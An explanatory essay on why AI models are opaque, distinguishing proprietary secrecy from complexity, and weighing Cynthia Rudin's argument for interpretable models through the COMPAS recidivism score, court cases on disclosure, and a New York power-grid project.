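# Secrecy and complexity as sources of opacity in AI, and Rudin's case for interpretable models

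## Two reasons a model can be a black box

In artificial intelligence, a model is a black box to anyone who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Courts, banks and hospitals use such models when they decide on parole, credit or treatment, so someone harmed by a wrong answer may have no way to find the mistake. A model can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is so large and intricate that nobody could follow it even with full access. Some models are both secret and too complex to follow.

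The difference matters because publishing a model ends secrecy but does not reduce complexity. It also matters to a well-known argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that for decisions that can seriously harm someone, organisations should use models that people can read, and should stop attaching explanations to models that people cannot read. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether readable models predict as well and whether the attached explanations deserve trust.

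### What a model is

A data-driven model is a formula that turns facts about a case, such as a person's age or number of prior arrests, into a prediction. These facts are called features. The formula also contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that make the predictions fit the known outcomes of past cases.

Rudin's paper prints a complete model small enough to work by hand. It estimates the chance that police will arrest a person again within three years of release. Having two or more prior arrests earns one point, and a longer record earns another. A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance earns a point, and so does being 18 to 24 at release; being 40 or over takes a point away. The total, *s*, runs from −1 to 4, and a small table converts it into a risk. Someone released at 45 with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk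 of 11.9%. Someone released at 22 with no prior arrests scores 1, which means 50.0%. (The percentages in the table follow the formula $1/(1+e^{1-s})$.)

An algorithm called RiskSLIM, not an expert, chose those points using past records. Every feature had to have a whole number of points between −10 and 10, and each feature with non-zero points added a penalty to the quantity the algorithm was trying to minimise. Most candidate features therefore ended up with zero points and dropped out.

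A neural network comes from the same kind of search without those restrictions. It passes numbers through layers of simple units, and a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of parameters. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure but, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not choose the final parameter values. Because the parameters interact, a developer can know every value and still understand little about why a particular input led to a particular output.

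### Secrecy, complexity and missing skill

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. In a 2023 interview with Quanta Magazine, she called the proprietary kind "somebody's secret sauce". According to an appendix to her paper, outsiders at least know which variables a complicated public model uses and what form it has, and they can try to analyse its parts. But with a secret model, even a simple one, they may not even be able to run it on a test case.

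An earlier paper, *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. The third arises because training optimises over a great many dimensions at once, and people do not reason that way. A spam filter, for example, may add up small weights for thousands of words. Anyone can read each weight, but the sum does not match any reason a person would give for discarding an email.

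Burrell's secrecy and mismatch correspond to Rudin's "proprietary" and "too complicated". Technical illiteracy has no counterpart in Rudin because she counts a model as too complicated only if no human can understand it. A model that a trained person can follow does not qualify, however many untrained people it baffles. Rudin is asking which model an organisation should build, and most remedies for illiteracy lie outside that choice. The lawyer John Danaher, in SCL's *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), suggests compulsory coding classes in the long run and, sooner, independent experts to advise the people affected. Leaving out illiteracy means that a model can pass Rudin's test and still be opaque to the prisoner whose parole depends on it.

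Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, keep the need for specialised knowledge on their list and add a problem they call nonintuitiveness. People may understand exactly what a model computes and still not know why the pattern holds. In the arrest table, for example, anyone can add the point for a local-ordinance arrest, but it is far from obvious why that arrest should weigh as much as being under 25. Rudin accepts something close to this when she writes that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not reflect a causal relationship. People can therefore learn what a model does by reading it, but still not know whether its rule is fair or sensible.

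In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) focuses on secrecy. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and describes three ways firms produce it. Real secrecy blocks access to information with a barrier such as a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know the information to keep it private. Obfuscation buries the information, as when a firm answers a request with 30 million pages of documents.

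That definition covers only what is remediable, so a network that nobody could ever follow would not count as opaque in Pasquale's sense. In an endnote he classes the irremediably unknown separately, as a mystery. The complexity that worries him is mostly made by people. He observes that financiers have responded to disclosure rules with more complicated transactions, and he wants regulators to limit complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. For technology companies, he judged complexity less important than secrecy. That judgement is now dated. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes all systems based on neural networks, including language models, as opaque both in practice and in principle.

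### Opaque to whom?

Zednik takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the idea that a system is opaque only relative to a person who, at a given time, does not know everything that matters for explaining it. Tomsett and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, turned this idea into a list of roles, which Zednik applies to a model that scores loan applicants. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which number to pass on. A back-office employee relies on that number to decide on the loan. The applicant is subject to the decision, the engineers must be able to find and change whatever produces a bad score, and a regulator wants to know whether the system obeys anti-discrimination law. Each of them could lack different knowledge about the system.

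Danaher imagines a bank refusing him a home loan because a credit-scoring company has flagged him as high-risk. When he asks why, the bank does not know either, since the code is the company's commercial secret. Whether the company's own employees can explain the score depends on the kind of model they use. If it is a points table, they can look up the answer. If it is a large neural network, they can print out every parameter and still be unable to explain the score. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) states that even a system's creators, with access to the source code, the trained parameters and the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision.

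*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) names three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but the affected person cannot, "standard" when the experts do not know the reasons either, and "deep" when the experts could not possibly find them out. It is hard to say how much opacity is deep. Humphreys meant what is impossible with limited time, money and computing power, and Zednik infers that better methods of analysis can reduce the amount of deep opacity.

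### Four combinations

Secrecy and complexity can occur separately or together, which gives four cases.

| | **Simple enough for a person to follow** | **Too complex for anyone to follow** |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | COMPAS, a commercial score of re-arrest risk used in US courts | A language model that customers can use only through its maker's service |
| **Open** | The arrest-risk points table | A language model whose parameters anyone can download |

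A model can be a black box simply because its formula is secret. The owner of COMPAS has its formula, but judges, defendants and researchers do not. Rudin reads the published documentation as showing that the model would be interpretable if it were not proprietary. Disclosure would then fully solve the problem for readers with some training. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats proprietary opacity as the simplest form because the barrier is a policy choice, which mandatory disclosure, audit access or exceptions to trade-secret law can remove. Danaher agrees that this is easy in principle, but expects corporate and governmental interests to resist. Without disclosure, outside testers can still measure how often the score is wrong if they can get scores and outcomes. Better public education would not help, because nobody outside the company may see the formula.

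A model can be fully open and still be a black box because it is complex. The public and the developers both have its parameters, but neither can explain how those parameters produced a particular output. Further disclosure would not help, and technical training would at best give outsiders the same understanding as the developers. The remaining options are outside testing, which measures errors without showing their cause, or a different, simpler model. Danaher favours simpler designs but warns that they may be somewhat less accurate. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) argues instead that opacity intrinsic to a complex model should be managed ethically rather than eliminated. That advice is reasonable if no simpler model would work as well, but Rudin disputes that premise.

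A closed language model is both secret and complex. Its maker knows its design and training data, which customers do not, but cannot explain a single answer any better than the owner of an open model can. Disclosure would let outsiders study the model's parts, but the model would still be complex. Making it understandable would also require replacing it with a simpler one. Outsiders can test the model before either step if the owner gives them access.

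Outsiders often cannot tell a simple secret model from a complex one. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used air-quality predictions from a proprietary machine-learning model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air as good when several others rated it dangerously bad and people were reporting ash on their cars. The fault may have been one that an outside expert could have spotted in minutes, or one that BreezoMeter's own engineers could not have traced. Rudin comments that "we will never find out". Owners of secret models also have a reason to avoid simple ones, since a rival could easily reconstruct a very short formula.

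**Open and simple.** The points table is openly available, and a person can check it by hand. It is opaque only to people who lack the skill to read it. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, and training or a competent adviser is enough to overcome it. The table still needs testing, because a readable model can make wrong predictions.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Replacing a complex model with a simpler one means building what Rudin calls an interpretable model. She describes it as "constrained in model form", so that it is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the field; a designer might require, for instance, that the predicted risk never falls as a certain variable rises. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as a change to training. Ordinary training minimises the average error on past cases.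 Theirs minimises

average error + *C* × interpretability penalty,

and can also rule out some models altogether. The constant *C* sets how much error the designer will accept for a more readable result. Suppose the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong, and each extra term costs 0.01. Then a term survives only if it cuts that share by at least one percentage point. In the arrest table the penalty counted features, and the outright ban was on fractional points.

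Rudin insists that no single definition of readability covers every domain. For structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, a readable model usually uses few features, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The same approach doesn't work for photographs, because limiting an image classifier to six pixels wouldn't make it easier to understand. Rudin and colleagues also allow for degrees of interpretability. People can follow the whole calculation in a fully interpretable model and some of it in a partially interpretable one. For most problems with tabular data, Rudin and colleagues prefer fully interpretable models.

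A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged. In the most common form, developers build a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour in terms that people understand. In Rudin's example, the second model might show that the black box rates people with overdue credit as more likely to default on a new loan. This describes the black box's behaviour but does not explain why such people default. In a footnote, Zednik distinguishes attempts to solve the black box problem by analysing a finished system from attempts to avoid it by changing how the system is developed.

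Many authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. Rudin and colleagues complain that mixing the terms obscures the arguments on both subjects. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defines interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems, which would leave Rudin's "interpretable model" without a meaning. A vendor who advertises "explainable AI" may be selling a points table, or a neural network with a second model attached to explain it.

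## Secret models: the COMPAS score and the dispute over disclosure

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known model that is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading ruling on the score. Judges later began to consult it at sentencing too. Severson (2026) reports in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* that hundreds of US jurisdictions use it.

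### How COMPAS produces a score

An official fills in a 137-item questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The output consists of a needs assessment, which covers matters such as employment, housing and substance abuse, and a risk assessment. The risk assessment has three bars, each running from 1 to 10, for the period before trial, any new offence and a violent offence. Severson writes that 1 to 4 usually means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, though cut-offs differ between jurisdictions.

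Much of the route from answers to bars is public. The software first combines related answers into subscales, such as history of violence. Northpointe's guide for practitioners then gives a formula for the violence score, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce. With a separate weight *w* for each term, it is

raw score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × vocational and educational problems + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance.

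The software then converts the raw score to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing it with the scores of a reference population. Northpointe discloses which questions are used in each subscale but withholds the weights and the rule for combining answers within a subscale.

Rudin holds that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, because the formula is a weighted sum of five numbers, the same kind of arithmetic as the arrest-risk points table. Experts built the model from surveys and criminological theory, without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Her view assumes that the guide describes the real model, which her own work with Wang and Coker gives reason to doubt.

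### One wrong answer on the form

In 2016 a parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described his case in The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017). Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but without knowing how COMPAS weighted the answers he couldn't show what difference it had made, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. The next year he went back to the board with the same score, argued that he deserved parole in spite of it, and was granted parole.

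With the formula, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score himself. Rudin and colleagues conclude from his case that showing people their inputs is not enough, and that the scoring mechanism must be open too. An official with the software could also have entered the corrected answer and obtained the new score without revealing the weights, but only if the official were willing to do so.

Rudin supposes that the people typing in the answers get 1% of them wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance that a form with *n* answers contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance depends heavily on which answers count.

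| **Answers counted** | **Chance of at least one mistake** |
|---|---|
| 130, roughly the whole questionnaire | 73% |
| 26, the questionnaire answers behind the violence score | 23% |
| 6, the vendor's count of inputs to the risk score | 6% |

A 2018 article said COMPAS had 137 inputs. The vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 serve the needs assessment and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only", but it did not list the six. The published formula for the violence score has five terms. The general score, as Rudin and colleagues describe it, also has five: two ages and three subscales. Whether the right count is five or six, most of these terms are subscales. The three in the violence score draw on 9, 12 and 5 questions, so that score uses 26 answers as well as the two ages.

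So equivant is right that the risk score doesn't use most of the questionnaire, and Rudin's 130 is too high a count of the answers where an error could change the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker later accepted, in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. But six is too low, because officials type in individual answers rather than subscale scores. On these assumptions, the fairest estimate is that about 23% of forms contain an error that could change the score.

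That is the chance of a wrong input, which may not produce a wrong score if the error is too small to move a person to the next point on the scale. The 1% is also an assumption, not a measurement. Typing errors affect simple, open tools as well. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone using a very simple scoring system entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The man was released before trial and murdered a bystander. Openness makes such a mistake easier to find, but only if someone checks.

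### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Eric Loomis also had a chance to check his answers, and the court thought that was enough. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS chart with high scores on all three bars and a warning against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

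Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that the secrecy of the formula violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument in July 2016. Loomis had seen the same chart as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers attached to it, such as the entry that he had 12 previous arrests, and he could point to other facts that made the score look wrong. Rodríguez could do all of this too, but it did not get his score corrected.

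The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may weigh it alongside other evidence, for example when setting the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

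- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood, because the trial judge had stated that it would have been exactly the same without the score.

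Judges who are warned that the weights are secret still don't know how to allow for them. Rudin and colleagues argue that if judges don't know how much a person's age or record added to the score, they can't tell how far to adjust it for something the database lacks, such as a new drug treatment programme. Judges also need to know what the score leaves out. It ignores the current charge, so a man in Florida charged with kidnapping, who had no earlier record, received a 1. Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this.

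Secrecy also hampered the appeal. Loomis believed COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared each person's result with those of others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its claim, and the court approved the use of gender to improve accuracy without deciding which side was right. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the score's history and accuracy, but the court had turned it down. The court was therefore partly responsible for its own lack of understanding, though the brief was unlikely to have included the weights.

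### ProPublica, its critics and the missing formula

Two months before the ruling, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. ProPublica had obtained the scores of roughly 10,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. White defendants who did reoffend had more often received low scores than black defendants who did. ProPublica also fitted a regression, a formula that predicted the score from race, age, sex and criminal history, and found that race still made a difference after allowing for the other factors.

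The company reanalysed the data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on a different standard, predictive parity, under which a given rating should mean the same chance of re-arrest whatever a person's race. The two standards can conflict. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60% of those rated high-risk and 30% of those rated low-risk are later re-arrested. The score then meets predictive parity. If 60 people in the first group are rated high-risk, 24 of them are not re-arrested, along with 28 of the low-risk people, so the score wrongly flagged 24 of the 52 people who were not re-arrested, or 46%. If only 30 people in the second group are rated high-risk, it wrongly flagged 12 of 61, or 20%.

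Anyone with the scores and the arrest records can calculate both measures, and publishing the weights would not change either one. This half of the dispute is about which kind of equality a court should want and has little to do with secrecy.

ProPublica used the regression, by contrast, to argue that race itself influenced the score. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin and colleagues identified one fault, the assumption that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, so if the score falls fastest among the young, a regression that assumes a straight line can attribute an effect of age to race.

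To find out how COMPAS treats age, they tried to recover that part of the formula from the outside. Every term except the two ages can only raise the score, so people with no known criminal history whose first arrest was the current one should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. On a plot of raw score against age, these people form the lower edge of the points. That edge would be a straight line if the guide's formula were right, but it was bent. Each extra year lowered the raw violence score by roughly 0.2 below about age 22, but by only 0.025 above 48.

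Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the effect of age and tested whether race helped to predict the rest of the score. Adding race barely helped, reducing the typical error of their most accurate model of the general score from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

This is a good reason to distrust ProPublica's regression, but it does not clear COMPAS. The researchers had data for only 4 of the 26 questionnaire answers behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violence score. They had none of the 12 answers on work and education, including how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Such answers could stand in for poverty, and the researchers could test for that only indirectly. They acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

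The researchers also found that some people with long criminal records had the lowest possible score. One man scored 1 despite a history that included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. His score could be the result of a typing error, a flaw in the researchers' own data, or the formula working as designed. Anyone with the formula and the man's answers could work out which.

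Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in 2020. They called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and wrote that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as nearly confirming that COMPAS treats age nonlinearly, and objected that practitioners would naturally take an equation literally. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer. However, outsiders could not check the company's corrections.

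Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring processes. If so, the formula is secret mainly from the people it scores, their lawyers and independent researchers. The company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change. Six years later, Severson still describes the weights as proprietary.

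Open formulas do not expose every kind of bias. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a comment on the reconstruction, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She pointed to audits of health-insurance and face-analysis software in which simple statistics on the outputs revealed obvious unfairness. Rudin and colleagues answered that ProPublica would probably not have singled out COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. That is a guess about journalists' motives, and Chouldechova's examples are stronger evidence. But an audit of outputs could not have shown Rodríguez how his wrong answer affected his score.

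### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Rudin and colleagues themselves give the commercial argument for secrecy. COMPAS took years of theoretical and empirical research, and a company is less likely to pay for such work if rivals can copy the result. Buccafusco (2025) cites a National Science Foundation survey in which companies in a range of industries rated trade secrets as important more often than any other form of intellectual property. A patent would protect a published formula, but patents on software of this kind have become harder to get in the United States, which makes secrecy more attractive.

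Rudin and colleagues answer that courts don't need to accept secrecy to get recidivism scores, since academics will build such models for free and a short list of rules predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS does. If that comparison is accurate, the investment argument fails for this use, though it could still hold where no open alternative exists.

BreezoMeter is a less clear case. Its secret model rated smoky air as good during California's 2018 wildfires. Rudin concedes that the company might never have developed its technology if it had been required to reveal its models, but she notes that the Environmental Protection Agency's free and well-tested air quality index would have given a reliable reading. The secret model was worse than the public one for people deciding whether to go outside that week, but a single failure doesn't show whether it was worse in general or whether the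 investment was worthwhile.

Rudin's broader complaint is that the incentives are poor, because the company that sells a score doesn't bear the harm when the score is wrong and someone spends extra years in prison. She compares this with the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Secrecy makes the problem worse because people harmed by a mistake can't trace it back to the company.

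Wexler argues in The New York Times that trade-secret law is meant to stop competitors from free-riding on someone else's work, and that defence lawyers are not competitors. In civil lawsuits, companies often show trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, a court order that limits what the recipients may do with them. Wexler wants the same rule to apply when someone's life or liberty is at stake.

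Courts have often refused to let defendants examine the source code of forensic software used against them. A California court sentenced Billy Ray Johnson to life without parole for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. The prosecution had relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA from crime scenes. Johnson's expert asked to see the source code and his lawyer offered to sign a protective order, but the court refused. The developer has told courts that disclosure would cause it irreparable harm by letting competitors steal the code. A protective order would address most of that concern, so it is hard to see why the offer was not enough. According to the ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have also denied defendants access to forensic source code on trade-secret grounds.

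A protective order would have been enough for Rodríguez, who needed only to recalculate his own score, but it would not have resolved the argument over race in Broward County, because researchers and journalists were not parties to a court case and wanted to publish their findings. They needed the model to be published in full, which is the remedy for what Pasquale calls remediable incomprehensibility. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) argues that the public has an interest in disclosure because nobody independent can guarantee that a secret commercial tool is fair or that it works.

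Another argument for secrecy is that people who know a formula will game it. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise it only by becoming more creditworthy, which benefits everyone. Her reply works well for the main inputs to a recidivism score, since nobody can change their age or erase an arrest. It works less well for self-reported answers. A defendant who knew that difficulty finding work raised the score would have a reason to deny it, and the denial would not make them less likely to reoffend. Her reply is weakest for systems such as spam filters, where a sender who knows the weights can change a few words and send the same junk. But courts could address the problem in COMPAS by dropping the questions whose answers are easiest to fake, without hiding the rest.

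### Disclosure rules in 2026

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The legislator who drafted the bill explained in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that he drew on Wexler's suggestions. The law took effect on July 1, 2019, and Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* lists it in the 2026 code.

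Under the statute, the public may inspect, audit and test all the documents, data and records that a builder used to create or validate a pretrial tool. When a court has considered such a tool, each party may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Builders and users may not invoke trade secrets to block discovery of the underlying records in criminal or civil cases, as the text on FindLaw shows. The bill in LegiScan's *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (2019) would also have required the state to validate each tool as free of bias before using it. The final law dropped that duty, which would have been hard to meet because the experts could not agree on what bias meant.

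Rodríguez lacked this right to review the calculations. But the statute applies only to pretrial tools in one state. Even if New York and Wisconsin had passed the same law, it might not have helped Rodríguez at a parole hearing or Loomis at sentencing.

States differ widely in their rules on risk scores, and the more a score decides by itself, the more a prisoner needs to be able to check it. Under *Loomis*, Wisconsin judges may consider a secret score as long as it does not decide the sentence. Louisiana gives its risk score far more power. ProPublica reports that a law there uses a score to restrict parole, and critics object that prisoners cannot improve the score through anything they do in prison.

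Abolishing trade-secret claims would not reveal every secret method. Wexler's later article *Law Enforcement Privilege* describes a separate doctrine that lets police and prosecutors use the results of secret investigative methods in court while withholding how those methods work. Because the state keeps these secrets, a law aimed at vendors like equivant would not affect them.

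## Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin formed her view of black boxes while working on New York City's electricity supply, before she thought of her work as interpretable machine learning. Her later argument relies on what happened on that project.

### The New York power grid

In 2004 Columbia University and the power company Con Edison began a project to predict which parts of New York City's grid would fail. One task was to rank manholes by their risk of a fire or explosion, which usually happens when the insulation on low-voltage cables breaks down. The records were in poor shape. Some of the cable data went back to the 1890s, and dispatchers had typed their notes on past incidents by hand. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012), counted at least 38 ways of writing "service box". At first they could match only about half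 of the cable records to manholes. Corrections raised that to about three-quarters.

Rudin first tried a black box. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she calls the result "a disaster" because the repairs she suggested based on it made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers. One model used the number of neutral cables, which carry no current, in each manhole. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, Rudin recalls the engineers telling her that neutral cables should not be in the model.

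The engineers were right. The cable records showed the recent state of the grid, and manholes had often received extra neutral cables after a serious event. A high share of neutral cables was therefore a sign of a past serious event, not a warning of a future one. To collect more objections of this kind, Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009), in *Report cards for manholes*, built a tool that profiled manholes for the engineers. It helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed predictive.

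According to Rudin, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while correcting and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. The most accurate models the team found were simple, with few, meaningful features. In a blind test on events in the Bronx in 2009, the 10% of manholes the team ranked riskiest included 8 of the 18 that had a serious event. A random 10% would have included about two.

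The project is good evidence that readable models help people find faults in data, but weaker evidence about which model to use once the data are clean. The 2012 paper states that with well-constructed features "any reasonable algorithm will perform well", so a black box trained on the corrected records might have done just as well. Disappointing results in a blind test might also have exposed the neutral-cable problem, but they would not have shown the engineers where to look. Rudin accepts that opaque algorithms can be useful during development, for example to find out how accurate a model can be. But if a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to replace it with an opaque one afterwards.

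### Five premises and a conclusion

Rudin's paper, which she circulated in 2018 and published in 2019, lists five problems with explaining black boxes. Together they make an argument:

1. Black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, particularly on structured data. (Complexity)
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box completely. (Complexity and secrecy)
3. An explanation often leaves out so much that people still don't know how the black box uses its information. (Complexity)
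4. People cannot easily combine a black box's prediction with facts that are not in the database. (Complexity and secrecy)
5. A black box with an explanation attached gives people two models to troubleshoot, and an overly complicated process invites mistakes. (Mainly complexity)

Conclusion: for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models where possible, instead of black boxes with explanations.

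**Accuracy.** Many researchers believed that more accurate models had to be harder to understand. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a chart of this trade-off to announce a programme on explainable AI. Rudin, who calls the chart "phony baloney" in slides for a talk (Rudin 2021), objects that it was not based on data and that its axes had no units. It also seemed to assume a fixed dataset, whereas the improvements in New York came from changing the data. The chart did not make clear which algorithms it compared, and she thinks it would be unfair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 neural network.

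These objections show that the chart is not evidence for a trade-off, but they don't rule one out. In the paper, Rudin claims only that a trade-off is not *necessary*. Rudin and colleagues go further in their 2021 survey, writing that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, but they accept that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

**Faithfulness.** Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected may not know whether theirs is one of them.

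This argument works well for complex models. But if a model is simple and secret, its owner could explain it perfectly by publishing the formula. Only outsiders have to approximate it, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. The argument also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrow statement, such as that a model never uses a person's postcode, can be completely true.

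Rudin objects that narrow explanations often give too little detail. One popular kind, a saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that affected an image classifier's output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two such maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which part of the picture the network used, but not how. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard, without explaining how.

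Judges who use COMPAS can't tell how much to adjust a score for a fact it leaves out, because the weights are secret. They would have the same problem with a complex model even if its owner published everything.

**Troubleshooting.** If an explanation looks wrong, the fault could be in the black box or in the explanation, so developers have to check both. Rudin also treats typing errors as a troubleshooting problem, but those depend on how many answers people type in, not on whether the model is interpretable.

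Rudin accepts that explanations can help with troubleshooting. She describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. She thinks an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. An explanation can therefore reveal a gross fault even if it is too inexact to justify a decision about one patient.

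None of the five premises is about secrecy alone, but Rudin's best-known cases of harm, the denied parole and the wrong air-quality reading, involved proprietary models. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2022) asks how interpretable models would have helped in such cases. Making the models interpretable would not have been enough without disclosing them, so these cases support Rudin's conclusion only because she counts a proprietary model as a black box no matter how simple it is.

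### How much depends on accuracy

The conclusion depends most on the claim about accuracy. If an interpretable model can be equally accurate, its only drawback is the effort of building it, and any one of the other four problems is reason enough to build it. If it is less accurate, those problems have to be serious enough to justify the extra errors.

Suppose a black box gets 100 out of 1,000 loan decisions wrong and a readable model gets 120 wrong. Staff can correct some of these errors if they notice them. If they catch 30 of the readable model's errors and 5 of the black box's, the readable model ends up with 90 wrong decisions and the black box with 95. If they catch only 15 of the readable model's errors, it ends up with 105 and the black box is better. (This assumes that the staff never overrule a correct prediction.)

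Hatherley (2025) similarly argues in *Data over dialogue* that better accuracy is not enough to show better outcomes in medicine. Rudin's conclusion can therefore hold even if the readable model is slightly less accurate, but only with evidence that people make better decisions with it.

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data. For images, she says only that "some forms of interpretability" are possible without losing accuracy. If the accuracy premise held only for structured data, her conclusion would still cover parole, credit and many medical risk scores. For scans, recordings and free text, it would weaken to advice to look for an interpretable model before settling for a black box. Caruana (2018), in *Justice May Be Blind But It Shouldn't Be Opaque*, shares her concern about black boxes in hospitals and courts and has built readable models himself, but he says that developers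 must often trade off accuracy and intelligibility.

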